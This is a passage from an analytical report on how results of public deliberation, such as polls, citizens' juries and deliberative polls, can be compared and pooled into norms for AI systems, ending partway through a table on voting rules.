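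Researchers have come to expect less difference between online and in-person deliberation. For a pair of polls on American foreign policy in 2003, Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar, in *Online versus Face-to-Face Deliberation*, expected online discussion to have effects similar to those of in-person discussion, but smaller. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, randomly assigned 671 Finns to meet in person, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on a platform with an automated one, and expected no difference in opinion change between the three groups. This test is bigger than Nesta's, and its subjects, drug policy and fuel prices, are more divisive. The conference abstract does not report results.

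### Closing rules and group size

A closing rule can change what people think, because people who must agree on a text may argue differently from people who will vote in secret. Different closing rules can also produce different results from the same opinions.

*Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (Setälä, Grönlund and Herne, 2010) reports a Finnish experiment on how procedure affects people's opinions. In November 2006, 135 people from a random sample of 2,500 met to consider whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant. They read a briefing, heard a panel of experts and talked in small groups. Half of the groups decided by secret ballot, and the other half had to write a common statement. The two halves did not differ systematically in how opinions changed or in signs of social pressure. People in the groups that wrote statements learned more about energy, and *Deliberation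 and civic virtue* (Grönlund, Setälä and Herne, 2010) reports a similar pattern for political trust and readiness for collective action.

With 135 people in small groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also compared the opinions of individuals, whereas an analyst combining results often has only the groups' outputs. Two groups of twelve could hold identical opinions, with seven members in favour of the plant and five against, but report them differently. One might report a ballot of 7 to 5, while the other writes that the plant has advantages and risks which the government should weigh carefully. The analyst would then record support from the first group and ambivalence from the second.

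A voting rule can change a group's conclusion even when the votes stay the same. The same 86 Irish ballots on cannabis produced opposite recommendations under two ways of counting. Thresholds can have a similar effect, which depends on group size. Suppose that 75% of a population accepts a norm and that organisers draw groups from it at random, each voting with an 80% threshold. If discussion changes nobody's mind, a group of 10 will pass the norm 53% of the time, a group of 20 will pass it 41% of the time, and a group of 40 only 30% of the time, because small groups are more likely to reach the threshold by chance. A developer who counted how many groups passed the norm would therefore find it more popular where the groups were smaller.

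Group size also affects whether a dissenter has an ally. If 20% of the population objects to a norm, a random group of six has a 34% chance of containing at least two objectors, and a group of twelve has a 73% chance. In psychologists' studies of mock juries, those with a minority of two or more were more likely to deadlock, and also more likely to overturn the view most members held at the start. Juries deadlocked more often when they had to be unanimous than when a majority could decide. Although these juries judged defendants rather than norms, a lone objector probably finds it hard to hold out in either setting.

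### Wording and response forms

Most of the evidence on question wording comes from people who never deliberated, because organisers can easily test wording by giving two versions of a question to random halves of a survey sample. In a 1941 experiment, the American researcher Donald Rugg asked some people whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should allow them. The questions seem to ask for the same decision, but 54% would forbid the speeches and 75% would not allow them, a difference of 21 points. Someone merging value judgments would probably treat "An AI system should not be allowed to give legal advice" and "AI systems should be forbidden to give legal advice" as one item.

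Deliberation might shrink such gaps, since people can talk through what a norm would mean in practice. It might also enlarge them, if the group spends two days thinking within the prompt's framing. The experiments described here used the same survey questions for everyone, so they provide no evidence either way.

Ratings and rankings can disagree even when they come from the same people with the same opinions. Suppose three people rate two norms from 0 to 10.

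| Person | Norm P | Norm Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 | 9 |
| Second | 10 | 9 |
| Third | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 7.3 | 9.0 |

Two of the three would rank P above Q, but Q has the higher average because the third person dislikes P so much. If two communities with these same views submitted their judgments differently, one as rankings and the other as ratings, they would appear to disagree about which norm was better. An analyst can recover rankings from ratings, apart from ties, but not the reverse. Ranking may also make people think harder about trade-offs and so change their opinions. Testing this would require randomly assigning deliberating groups to rank or rate. OpenAI's participants did both, but they ranked responses and rated criteria, so their data don't allow a direct comparison.

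### Facilitation and structured discussion

Medicine has a longer record of comparing ways to run a discussion, because expert panels write clinical guidelines and need a method of reaching agreement. In the *nominal group technique*, members make private judgments, see how the group judged, and then hold a structured discussion of the results in person. In the *Delphi method*, they do much the same by questionnaire and never meet. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman, 2006), a review for the World Health Organization, relied mainly on an earlier review of 16 comparisons of the nominal group technique with informal discussion, 11 of Delphi with informal discussion, and seven of the two formal methods with each other. That earlier review found that formal methods generally do as well as informal ones or better, though it is hard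 to tell which formal method is best.

"Better" often meant closer to a known answer. Researchers had asked groups to estimate the diameter of Jupiter, for example, or to rank items by their usefulness for survival on the moon, where experts could supply the right order. Value judgments have no known answer to check against, so these results don't help a developer decide whether to trust one community's structured panel over another's open discussion. A more relevant study compared the statements that a formal and an informal process produced for guidelines on lower back pain. The statements were similar in substance, although some of the formal ones were more specific. The earlier review also found very little research on facilitators, but described them as likely to influence decisions.

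A small trial at the University of Leuven in Belgium also dealt with back pain. Heselmans, Aertgeerts and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 120 nursing and midwifery students to groups of eight, as reported in *Human Computation as a New Method for Evidence-Based Knowledge Transfer*. Seven groups discussed four clinical scenarios face to face. The other eight used an online game that paired students anonymously to choose answers. If a pair disagreed, they saw the evidence and each other's choice, then tried again. Everyone then saw their whole group's answers and gave a final answer.

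The trial found no significant difference in how far groups moved towards the evidence or towards agreement. Yet on the use of drugs, the groups that played the game moved further towards the evidence by 0.89 standard deviations, which most researchers would call a large effect. With only 15 groups, a difference would have to be more than one and a half standard deviations to have a good chance of reaching significance. Comparisons of procedures that report "no significant difference" often had too few groups to tell whether there was one.

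Facilitation matters partly because of *group polarisation*, in which group members move further in the direction most of them already leaned. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, describe an experiment by Strandberg and Berg in which opinions polarised without a facilitator but not with one. If that holds generally, two communities that start with the same opinions could end up with different ones because only one had a facilitator. Planning Cells would be an obvious case to check, since they leave small groups to talk on their own.

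*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers in which about half reported that deliberation increased polarisation and half that it decreased it. Its own data come from two online forums that Meta held with Stanford, one on the metaverse in 2022 with 6,342 people and one on generative AI in 2023 with 1,529. Control groups took both surveys without briefing or discussion. Opinions consistently converged in the control groups, but among people who deliberated they converged on some questions and spread out on others.

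Goyal and colleagues also measured whether deliberation changed people's positions relative to each other, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs of people who keep their order − pairs who swap) ÷ all pairs

If three people score a proposal 3, 5 and 8 before deliberating and 5, 7 and 10 afterwards, all their scores have risen by 2 but the order is the same, so τ is 1. If they score it 6, 5 and 8 afterwards, one of the three pairs has swapped order and τ is 1/3. Those who deliberated had a lower τ than the controls on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023.

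Both results make it harder to correct for procedure afterwards. Because people change places when they deliberate, an analyst cannot reproduce the effect by adding, say, half a point to every answer in a quick poll. That correction might get the overall average right but still be wrong about particular people or subgroups. Answering a survey twice also narrows opinion by itself, so deliberation does not account for all of the difference between a one-off poll and the final survey of a deliberative poll.

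### Different results under the same procedure

All these comparisons assume that a procedure has a typical result. Researchers need to run the same procedure several times to know how much its results vary.

Thompson and colleagues held three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland between October 2013 and February 2014. Each jury met on two Saturdays to decide on principles for wind farm development, with the same structure and facilitators. The researchers chose one town with no wind farm nearby, one with a wind farm in early planning, and one with a large wind farm operating. Jurors' views on wind power, measured on a scale from −12 to 12, changed in quite different directions.

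| Jury | Nearby wind farm | Jurors | Start | After the witnesses | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coldstream | None | 15 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh | Planned | 14 | 0.4 | −6.6 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy | Running | 18 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Coldstream and Helensburgh were about two points apart at the start and nine points apart by the end. Their principles also differed. Helensburgh's was the only one of the three juries that did not call for public involvement in decisions.

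Thompson and colleagues held one jury in each town, so someone merging these results cannot tell how much of the gap is due to local circumstances and how much to who happened to attend. People in Helensburgh faced a new development, and many local jobs depended on a nuclear submarine base, which may be why several jurors preferred nuclear power. But the jury was also unbalanced. Ten of its 14 members were men, and most of the recruits who did not turn up had expressed moderate support for wind energy. The one juror who favoured wind farms throughout reported feeling like "the only one". A second jury in Helensburgh, with the missing supporters present, might have reached a much milder conclusion.

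The timing of the changes suggests that the choice of briefing and witnesses matters. Across all three juries, support for wind power fell by 3.1 points on the day of the witnesses and by only 0.8 on the day of deliberation. The witnesses came first, so any early change would show up on their day. However, Thompson and colleagues point to Canadian citizens' assemblies that began with discussion, where the information session still had the most influence. An Irish control group received the same information packs as a mini-public but did not deliberate, and its views changed less, so information alone does not explain all of the change. Two of Coldstream's five witnesses differed from those the other juries heard, but Thompson and colleagues judged that this had little effect. None of this work randomly assigned groups to different witnesses, which would be needed to measure how much a one-sided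 briefing could distort a group's judgment.

A stricter test of repeatability gives the same people the same task twice. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) did this in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* They changed the pseudonyms that jurors saw, so that members of a reconvened jury did not realise they had met before, and compared the jury's decisions on similar cases. The study had 1,403 participants, and juries were consistent about 63% of the time, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. When the researchers combined the votes of people who had not discussed the case, the figure was about 46%.

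Juries were as consistent as individuals, although Hu and colleagues had expected that a chance remark early in a discussion could send the same jury in different directions. This is only partly reassuring, because some of the consistency came from discussion hardening the majority's initial view, and a group can be consistent because it reliably silences its minority. At 63% consistency, the same people following the same procedure still gave inconsistent decisions in more than a third of comparisons. Some of that inconsistency may be reasonable, because the cases were similar but not identical. Different juries from the same population would presumably vary more, because both the people and the conversation would differ.

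A study by Goyal and colleagues suggests one reason discussions end differently. In 2021, 617 people from 38 American colleges and universities discussed political, economic and climate reforms in 116 online groups. The researchers used a language model to code 6,232 of their statements. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, even after the researchers adjusted for initial opinions. The link was stronger when speakers gave good reasons, and it was weaker but still present among members who had said nothing on the topic. This fits Spada and Peixoto's worry that one persuasive speaker can sway a whole group, but nobody assigned the arguments at random, so the study doesn't prove that they caused the shifts.

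### Which features move results

For someone with a merger to carry out, the evidence supports different working assumptions about different parts of the procedure.

| Feature | State of the evidence | Reasonable assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing and counting rules | Can reverse a result without changing any opinions | Recount individual answers under one rule where possible |
| Wording | Moves survey answers by large amounts; untested in the deliberation experiments above | Treat different wordings as different items |
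| Long panels against short meetings | Larger shifts on some attitudes, but time, size, experts and cases all varied together | Expect differences on closely balanced items |
| Online or in person | No clear difference in average attitude shifts; possible effect on who takes part | Pool cautiously after checking who took part |
| Secret ballot or agreed statement | No detected effect on individual opinions in one small experiment | Compare members' own answers, not the outputs |
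| Composition | Like-minded groups may polarise; hard to separate from place | Check initial opinions before crediting a result to a community |
| Facilitation | Some evidence that it prevents polarisation | Find out which groups had a facilitator |
| Length, size or number of experts alone | The health trial varied them together | Do not apply a standard correction |
| Ratings or rankings; different briefings | None of the experiments above randomised either | Do not assume that they are equivalent |

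Most of the randomised comparisons were run in the United States, Britain or Finland, and the effects may not transfer to other countries. In Finland, people who had to agree on a statement changed their opinions in much the same way as people who voted in secret. A secret ballot might matter much more in a community where contradicting an elder in public is rude. A developer with groups in many countries would have to test that by running both procedures in the same community.

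## Deciding which results may be pooled and putting them in a common form

Pooling online and in-person groups may be misleading for some purposes but not others, so the first step is to choose the *target*, the quantity or decision that the pooled result should represent. A developer that consults the public usually wants to know what the public thinks now, what it would think if it knew more, or what particular communities have decided for themselves. Research on aligning AI models gives little help in choosing among these. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of such research, found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by "values".

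### What the result should represent

To estimate current opinion, an analyst needs answers from people who resemble the public in what they know as well as in age and income. The analyst can use an ordinary poll of a representative sample, or the survey that participants in a deliberative poll answer before discussion. The participants' final answers are unsuitable because by then they have spent a weekend questioning experts, which few other people have done.

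If the aim is to measure informed opinion, the pool should include the answers given after deliberation and exclude the ordinary poll. The participants must still resemble the public before they deliberate, or their changes of opinion will be a poor guide to how other people's would change. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the result of a deliberative poll as a hypothetical public will, limited to a set of options fixed in advance.

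A community that decides for itself need not resemble any other group, but it needs the authority to decide. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies", modelled on mini-publics, in which people would consent collectively to uses of data. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes that cities set up standing panels of residents to keep the official record of which values are settled and which are contested. This would limit how planners may use AI. Few existing groups have such powers. In the vast majority of the cases that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė studied, the group only gave advice.

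A rule that a community adopts for itself, as the Second Life Project did, can apply to that community alone. An analyst has to merge such rules only if one system must follow all of them.

Few results fit more than one target.

| Result | What the public now thinks | What it would think if informed | What a community has decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry-wide forum, survey before discussion | Yes, for the US and India | No | No |
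| Industry-wide forum, survey after discussion | No | Yes, for the US and India | No |
| Global Dialogues, sixth round | Roughly, since participants had signed up for online studies | No | No |
| Helensburgh jury on wind farms | No | Weak evidence from one unbalanced jury | No |
| Second Life Project's constitution | No | No | Yes, for its own chatbot |

The developer also has to decide what its model should do when people disagree. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. A model might lay out the range of views that people hold, answer from a perspective it has been given, or give each answer as often as a particular population would. A model that lays out the range should include a view held by 5% of people, and its developer can use a text that a group agreed on even if it gives no percentages. Such a text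 is almost useless for matching frequencies, and a developer deciding whether a norm has enough support to enter a constitution also needs percentages.

Whatever the aim, the target must specify whose judgments it represents. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an answer. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall figure of 50%.

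### Is a change of mind an error?

Deliberation is meant to change people's minds. If acceptance of a norm falls during a two-day panel, an analyst could see the fall as a distortion to remove before comparing the panel with a poll, or as the panel's most valuable result.

Survey statisticians face an easier version of this problem. People may answer the same question differently online and face to face, for instance because they want to look good to an interviewer, and the two modes also reach different people. In *Adjusting measurement bias in sequential mixed-mode surveys using re-interview data*, Klausch, Schouten and colleagues (2015) aim to convert all the answers to one "benchmark" mode. They treat answers in that mode as true and let the analyst choose the benchmark. The choice isn't always obvious, even for factual questions. *Evaluating bias of sequential mixed-mode designs against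 benchmark surveys*, a study of the Dutch crime victimisation survey, used two benchmarks because the true answers were unknown. Choosing a benchmark for value judgments is harder because nobody can look up whether a norm is acceptable, whereas there is at least a fact about whether someone's bicycle was stolen.

Anyone correcting for procedure must therefore choose a *reference procedure* to which all the results should be converted. To see how much the choice matters, suppose that communities A and B had each gone through both procedures.

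| | Community A | Community B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After an hour's reading and a poll | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |
| After a two-day panel | 65% | 40% | 52.5% |

If the developer requires two-thirds support, the norm passes with the poll as the reference procedure and fails with the panel. When each community has gone through only one procedure, statistical methods may be able to estimate the missing numbers, but they can't determine which procedure to use as the reference.

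James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed deliberative polling, argues for using the answers people give after deliberating. One person's vote or opinion makes almost no difference to national policy, so most people have little reason to study it, and ordinary polls largely record impressions of headlines. He cites a 2011 Japanese deliberative poll about moving pensions into individual investment funds. Support was 69% before deliberation, close to the figure in ordinary polls, and fell to 29% once participants had considered the risk to their own retirement. Fishkin sees no reason for a government to prefer the opinion of a majority that has not thought about the question.

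The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting such a sample decide for everyone else. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she calls deference "blind" when people have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would reach on reflection. A Japanese voter who liked the investment funds cannot know whether deliberation would have changed their mind, because 29% of the participants heard the same evidence and still supported the funds. Fishkin answers that voters can look at the reasons for the shift and need not follow it blindly. To Lafont, a voter who does that is relying on their own judgment rather than the sample's.

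This is a strong objection to giving a panel the final say, but it doesn't support using ordinary polls instead, because Lafont considers deferring to a majority of the whole citizenry just as blind. The objection mostly limits what a developer can claim, since the public may not support a rule that an informed sample favoured. Users who never deliberated deserve to hear the reasons for the rule and have a chance to dispute them.

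Fishkin's argument does not depend on there being a correct answer to ethical questions, because people can understand the risks of a pension scheme better or worse whatever the truth about ethics. A developer might instead argue that deliberation brings people closer to the correct norm. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that arguments of this kind assume that a correct answer exists. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a common motive for consulting the public, which is uncertainty about whether such an answer exists or how to find it.

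Some changes of mind deserve more respect than others. Someone may turn against a norm because a witness described a harm they had never considered, or because a forceful neighbour dominated the discussion. An analyst who wants informed opinion should list what is supposed to change people's minds, such as balanced evidence and time to question it, and count the effects of anything else as error. The reference procedure is then one that provides the things on the list and as little else as possible. Reasonable people will write different lists, so the analyst should publish theirs. If the analyst instead assumed that values don't change, every shift would count as error. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* found that 53% of papers treated values as static.

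### A record for each group

The analyst needs the same information about every group to apply a target. This one-page record covers the checks Wu and Bodhwani recommend for survey data and the features of deliberation that can change a result.

| Entry | What to write down |
| --- | --- |
| Task | The question the organiser set; who receives the result; whether it binds anyone |
| People | The population; the method of recruitment; how many people the organiser invited, how many accepted and how many finished |
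| Date | When people answered, and anything relevant that has changed since |
| Units | The number of separate discussions and the people in each; overlap with other projects |
| Discussion | Hours, mode and facilitation |
| Information | Briefing and witnesses, and who chose and checked them |
| Items | Exact wording, language and order; who wrote them; what the organiser removed |
| Response form | Every available answer, including "pass" or "neutral" |
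| Closing rule | How answers became a result; any threshold; what each percentage is a percentage of |
| Earlier answers | Anything that participants answered before the discussion |
| Later edits | Who merged or reworded items, and whether participants approved the changes |
| Data | Individual answers, totals, verdicts or only a text |

The entry for units is easy to get wrong because large online events have several layers. On the Stanford platform that Goyal and colleagues studied, 5 to 12 people typically meet in a room. Rooms that run in parallel with the same agenda form a room group, one or more room groups make up a session, and one or more sessions make up an event. Since people in the same room don't give independent answers, the record should include the number of rooms as well as the number of participants.

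The rules for leaving results out should be in place before anyone looks at the results, since it is easy to find fault with a group whose answer is inconvenient. Good reasons to leave a result out of a pool include the following:

- The people or the procedure don't fit the target, such as a quick poll when the target is informed opinion.
- The item has a different meaning. "Ask before acting" and "ask before paying" should not share a row.
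- The same people already appear in another result, as in OpenAI's 2025 study and the CoVal dataset.
- Nobody can establish the closing rule, or what a percentage refers to.
- The target is informed opinion and the group heard only one side.
- Events have overtaken the item, for example because AI agents can now do something that participants assumed was impossible.

An extreme result is not a good reason to exclude a group. A rule against outliers would have excluded the Helensburgh jury, the only one of the three Scottish juries in a town facing a new wind farm. The lopsided attendance there is a better reason for caution, and would be equally good if the jury's result had not been extreme.

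A developer should publish excluded results next to the pooled figure, with the reason for excluding them, because a small group whose vote can't be pooled may be the only one that noticed a particular harm. If the rules leave only one group, the developer should report that group's result as it stands.

### Converting rankings, ratings and ballots

An analyst can turn detailed answers into simpler ones but can't reverse the process. The best common form is therefore the most detailed one that every group's data can supply. The original answers should stay on file.

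An analyst can convert rankings to *pairwise comparisons*, which record how many people prefer one option to another. Someone who ranks P above Q above R prefers P to Q, P to R and Q to R. A ranking of *k* options yields *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons, so each participant who ranked four responses for OpenAI supplied six per prompt. The conversion helps when groups ranked different lists. If one group ranked P, Q and R and another ranked Q, R and S, the analyst can pool their comparisons of Q with R, but neither group has compared P with S.

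The six comparisons come from one person, so counting them as six voters would exaggerate the evidence. You also can't recover the voters' full rankings from the pairwise totals. If one voter ranks P, Q, R and another ranks R, Q, P, every pairwise comparison is a 1–1 tie. The same is true if they rank Q, P, R and R, P, Q, even though one voter now puts Q first and neither did before.

Published counts may not supply every pairwise comparison. The Irish cannabis vote had five options, which make ten pairs, but the round-by-round totals give a comparison for only one pair. The last round compared the health-led approach with legalisation, if a marked option counts as preferred to an unmarked one. An analyst would need the ballots to compare the other nine pairs.

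An analyst can convert each person's ratings to ranks. This removes differences in how people use a scale, since some give everything an 8 or a 9 while others rarely go above 5. But it also removes the difference between liking and disliking. On CoVal's scale from −10 to 10, someone who rates three norms 9, 8 and 7 wants all of them, and someone who rates them −1, −5 and −9 wants none, yet both rank them in the same order. The analyst can preserve some of this distinction by also recording whether each rating was above or below zero.

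Ratings that measure different things should not be pooled, even if their scales look alike. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), 86 people judged proposals such as schools promoting healthy use of generative AI. They rated their agreement with each proposal from 1 to 7 and its priority as low, medium or high. A person can strongly agree with a proposal and still consider it a low priority, so a "low" priority rating does not convert to a 1 or a 2 on the agreement scale.

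Converting ballots to shares requires choosing a denominator. Mushkani reports a workshop in Montréal at which residents compared images of public spaces from two versions of an image generator, one of them trained on earlier participants' preferences. In 2,100 comparisons, they preferred the trained version 700 times and the original 300 times, and chose "neutral" 1,100 times. The trained version therefore won 33% of all comparisons, or 70% of those in which people expressed a preference. Two projects that use different denominators will appear to disagree even when their participants answered identically. Mushkani prefers to keep the neutral answers, which were more common when images looked alike or did not show enough to judge by.

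Shares also don't show how many people would accept a whole set of norms. If 60% accept norm P and 60% accept norm Q, anywhere from 20% to 60% accept both. Most people could therefore reject a constitution as a package even if each of its norms is popular.

### Anchor items and vignettes

Answers in the same form may still come from people who read the question differently or had different information. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, explains that measurement means comparing something with a standard, or anchor. Sometimes the anchor is external, as when researchers use public records to check whether people voted. Value judgments have no such record, so an analyst has to use the questionnaires themselves to link the groups. An *anchor item* is an item put to every group in identical words to provide this link.

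When groups answer an anchor item matters as much as how it is worded. Suppose 70% of group A accept a norm in a poll after an hour's reading, and 40% of group B's panellists accept it after two days of discussion. If both groups answer only at the end, the 30-point gap could come from the procedures or from differences that already existed. If B's panellists also do the same reading and answer the same poll before their discussion, and 55% accept the norm, then support fell by 15 points over the panel and the other 15 points were there from the start. The panellists may still not represent B as a whole, because they are people who agreed to give up two days. Answering twice can also affect the second answer.

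Klausch and colleagues propose a similar link for surveys, in which some of the people who answered in one mode answer again in another. They assume that the earlier interview doesn't influence the later one, which is plausible if several weeks have passed and people have forgotten what they said. With deliberation, the poll has to come before the panel, because participants can't choose to forget the arguments they heard. An organiser who has only polled A can still invite some of the respondents to a panel, but one who has only held a panel in B has to poll other people from B, because it is too late to find out what the panellists would have said beforehand.

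Good anchor items divide opinion. Nearly everyone accepts that an AI system should be fair, so that item would show two communities agreeing even if they agreed on nothing else. Several anchor items are also better than one. If A is about 15 points above B on five anchor items and 20 points below on a sixth, the communities may hold different views on that subject, or they may have understood the words differently. The analyst should ask some participants what they took the item to mean. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, note that relying on expert-approved anchor questions leaves open how the experts know that everyone understands the questions in the same way.

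King and colleagues offer a different solution for rating scales. They quote the economist Amartya Sen's observation that Kerala has India's highest literacy and longevity but also, by a wide margin, its highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, where lives are short and medical facilities poor, has one of the lowest rates. People in the two states evidently apply different standards when they call themselves ill.

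An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of a hypothetical case that people rate on the same scale they use for their own answer. King and colleagues asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address their concerns, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They asked the same question about invented characters, including Moses, who lacks clean water, cannot vote and "suffers in silence". A respondent who chooses "some say" for both themselves and Moses is evidently using the phrase to mean very little say.

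Organisers could adapt the method to AI norms. For example, they could ask how much control users should have over an AI agent, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete), and then how much control a user has over an agent that books travel freely but asks before paying.

| | Control users should have | Control the described agent gives | Compared with that agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person in A | 4 | 4 | Wants the same amount of control |
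| Person in B | 3 | 2 | Wants more |

On the raw ratings, the person in A wants more control. Measured against the same agent, the person in B is more demanding.

The method needs two assumptions. Under *response consistency*, people use the scale in the same way for their own answer and for the vignette. Under *vignette equivalence*, everyone understands the described case in the same way, apart from random error. Deliberation threatens vignette equivalence. When residents in one of Mushkani's projects rated photographs of streets and then discussed them, some reinterpreted the criteria or noticed different details. A panel that has spent two days on AI agents might notice that the travel agent passes on the user's passport number before it asks about payment. Poll respondents might miss this, so the two groups would in effect be rating different agents.

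Vignettes are also unsuitable for the question a developer most wants answered. If people disagree about how *acceptable* the travel agent is, they differ in values, and a correction that assumed they all found it equally acceptable would erase the difference the consultation set out to measure. Vignettes can help establish what people mean by "a lot of control", but the vote on the norm needs anchor items.

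### Items that a group never saw

If a group never saw an item, its judgment on that item should be treated as missing rather than as a rejection. Suppose that groups C, D and E each have 100 members, that 80 in C and 70 in D accept a norm, and that E's organiser never asked about it. Counting everyone in E as opposed gives 50% support. Leaving E out gives 75%, which is a good estimate for all three groups only if E resembles the others. Without that assumption, support across the three groups could be anywhere from 50% (if nobody in E accepts the norm) to 83% (if everybody does).

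Missing items are common. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI each voted on about 35 of more than a thousand statements, so most of the possible votes were never cast. The organisers also removed some statements as irrelevant, and their removal is not evidence of what the public thinks of them. Wu and Bodhwani observe that people cannot choose a viewpoint that is not among the options.

Silence is harder to interpret when a group sets its own agenda. Members who never mentioned a norm may have opposed it, run out of time or thought it too obvious to write down. The safest practice is to code "rejected", "passed or neutral", "could have raised it but did not" and "never saw it" separately, and to count only "rejected" as a vote against.

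### Verdicts and agreed texts

A verdict contains less information than a share, but often enough to be useful. Suppose that 62% of a group of 100 people accept a norm in a poll. Another group of 100 votes on the same norm and reports only whether support reached 80%. If *s* is the unreported percentage in favour, support in the two groups together is (62 + *s*)/2%.

| What the threshold group reports | Possible values of *s* | Pooled support |
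| --- | --- | --- |
| The norm passed | 80 to 100 | 71% to 81% |
| The norm failed | 0 to 79 | 31% to 71% |
| Nothing | 0 to 100 | 31% to 81% |

A pass narrows the range of pooled support to ten points and guarantees a large majority. A failure rules out very little, since support in the two groups combined could still be more than two-thirds (up to 70.5% before rounding). Counting a failure as a vote against the norm would therefore be a serious mistake. A simple-majority rule would have been less informative after a pass, with pooled support anywhere from 57% to 81%, but more informative after a failure, with a range of 31% to 56%.

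These ranges cover every possible vote in the threshold group, so we don't have to guess its level of support. Replacing a pass with 90%, the midpoint, would give a single figure of 76% and hide the uncertainty. The ranges do depend on both groups having answered the same question. If members of the threshold group voted on whether they "would be fine with" the norm, the ranges can still be calculated but have no clear meaning.

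The same reasoning applies to the American public constitution's cutoff of 0.723. Because the score multiplies the two opinion groups' agreement rates and neither can exceed 100%, a statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in both groups to reach the cutoff, and one with 100% in one group and 72% in the other would have fallen short.

An agreed text does not give even these limits, because no known rule connects the number of supporters to what the group wrote. A result under the 80% threshold is evidence about the level of support because the analyst knows which votes would have produced a pass. The Australian text on gene technology could reflect either wide support for the licence fee or a compromise, so for pooling it belongs in the bottom row of the table, with the group that reported nothing.

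A group can strongly agree on a finished document while only weakly supporting some of its sentences. So although *From Clicks to Consensus* reports that mini-publics typically show high rates of agreement, an analyst can't assume 90% support for everything in an agreed text. The wording may also leave the group's position on an item unclear. For example, a group that writes "agents should respect the user's wishes in financial matters" has not clearly accepted or rejected the item "an agent should ask before it pays".

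A formal unanimity requirement is different if members vote separately on each recommendation. It is then a 100% threshold, so a pass would put pooled support in the example at exactly 81%. Organisers who want a text can get the same benefit without requiring unanimity by holding a secret ballot on each recommendation once the text is finished and including some anchor items on the ballot.

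## Pooling by voting rules

When two groups have ranked the same options and the analyst has every ballot, the obvious way to pool the rankings is to count all the ballots together under a single rule. Voting theorists have worked out which rules respect the groups' own choices when electorates merge. Their theorems also help when the ballots are lost and the analyst knows only which option each group chose.

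### Groups that already agree

If two groups separately choose the same option, it would be odd for them to choose a different one together. *Reinforcement* makes this idea precise. Write *f*(*P*) for the set of options that a voting rule *f* selects from a collection of ballots *P*, and *P* + *P*′ for the combined ballots of two groups with no members in common. In the definition that Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, use, the rule satisfies reinforcement if

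*f*(*P* + *P*′) = *f*(*P*) ∩ *f*(*P*′) whenever *f*(*P*) ∩ *f*(*P*′) is not empty.

The symbol ∩ denotes the options in both sets. If one group's result is a tie between *x* and *y* and the other group chooses *x* alone, then *x* alone must win the merged vote. If the two groups have no winner in common, the condition does not apply.

Some popular rules fail this test. One of them, which Ireland's assembly used to vote on cannabis, repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest votes. For example, two groups of 13 people might use it to choose between three options.

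| First choices | Group 1 | Group 2 | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x* | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| *y* | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| *z* | 3 | 6 | 9 |

In group 1, *z* is eliminated first. If its three supporters all rank *x* second, *x* then beats *y* by 7 to 6. In group 2, *y* is eliminated first, and if its supporters also rank *x* second, *x* beats *z* by 7 to 6. So *x* wins in both groups. But when the analyst merges the ballots, *x* has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first.

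*Scoring rules* avoid this. Each voter gives a fixed number of points to their first choice, a fixed number to their second, and so on, and the option with the most points wins. Under plurality voting, only the first choice gets a point. Under the rule that Jean-Charles de Borda presented to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, the last choice gets 0 points, the next-to-last gets 1, and each higher place is worth one more. Combining two groups adds their points together, so an option that scores at least as high as every rival in both groups also does so overall, and a rival can tie with it overall only by tying with it in both groups.

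Peyton Young's 1975 theorem covers voting rules that treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and let enough copies of one group's ballots outweigh any fixed set of other ballots, except that the other ballots may break ties. As Brandt and colleagues summarise it, such a rule satisfies reinforcement if and only if it is a scoring rule, provided the number of potential voters is unlimited. Dropping the outweighing condition also admits rules that use a second scoring rule to break ties. Smith's *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (1973) had already characterised the "point systems" that rank all the options. Its main conditions were much the same, according to Chebotarev and Shamis's *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (1997).

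Many consultations on AI collect votes or ratings instead of rankings. Chebotarev and Shamis list a theorem by Roger Myerson that extends the result to ballots of any form. The rule is again to give each option a fixed number of points for each ballot and add them up. Counting "agree" votes and summing ratings both work this way. Group-aware consensus, the score behind the American public constitution, multiplies agreement rates instead, and it fails reinforcement. In the next example, two communities each contain the same two opinion groups, and all the groups are the same size.

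| | First community | Second community | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
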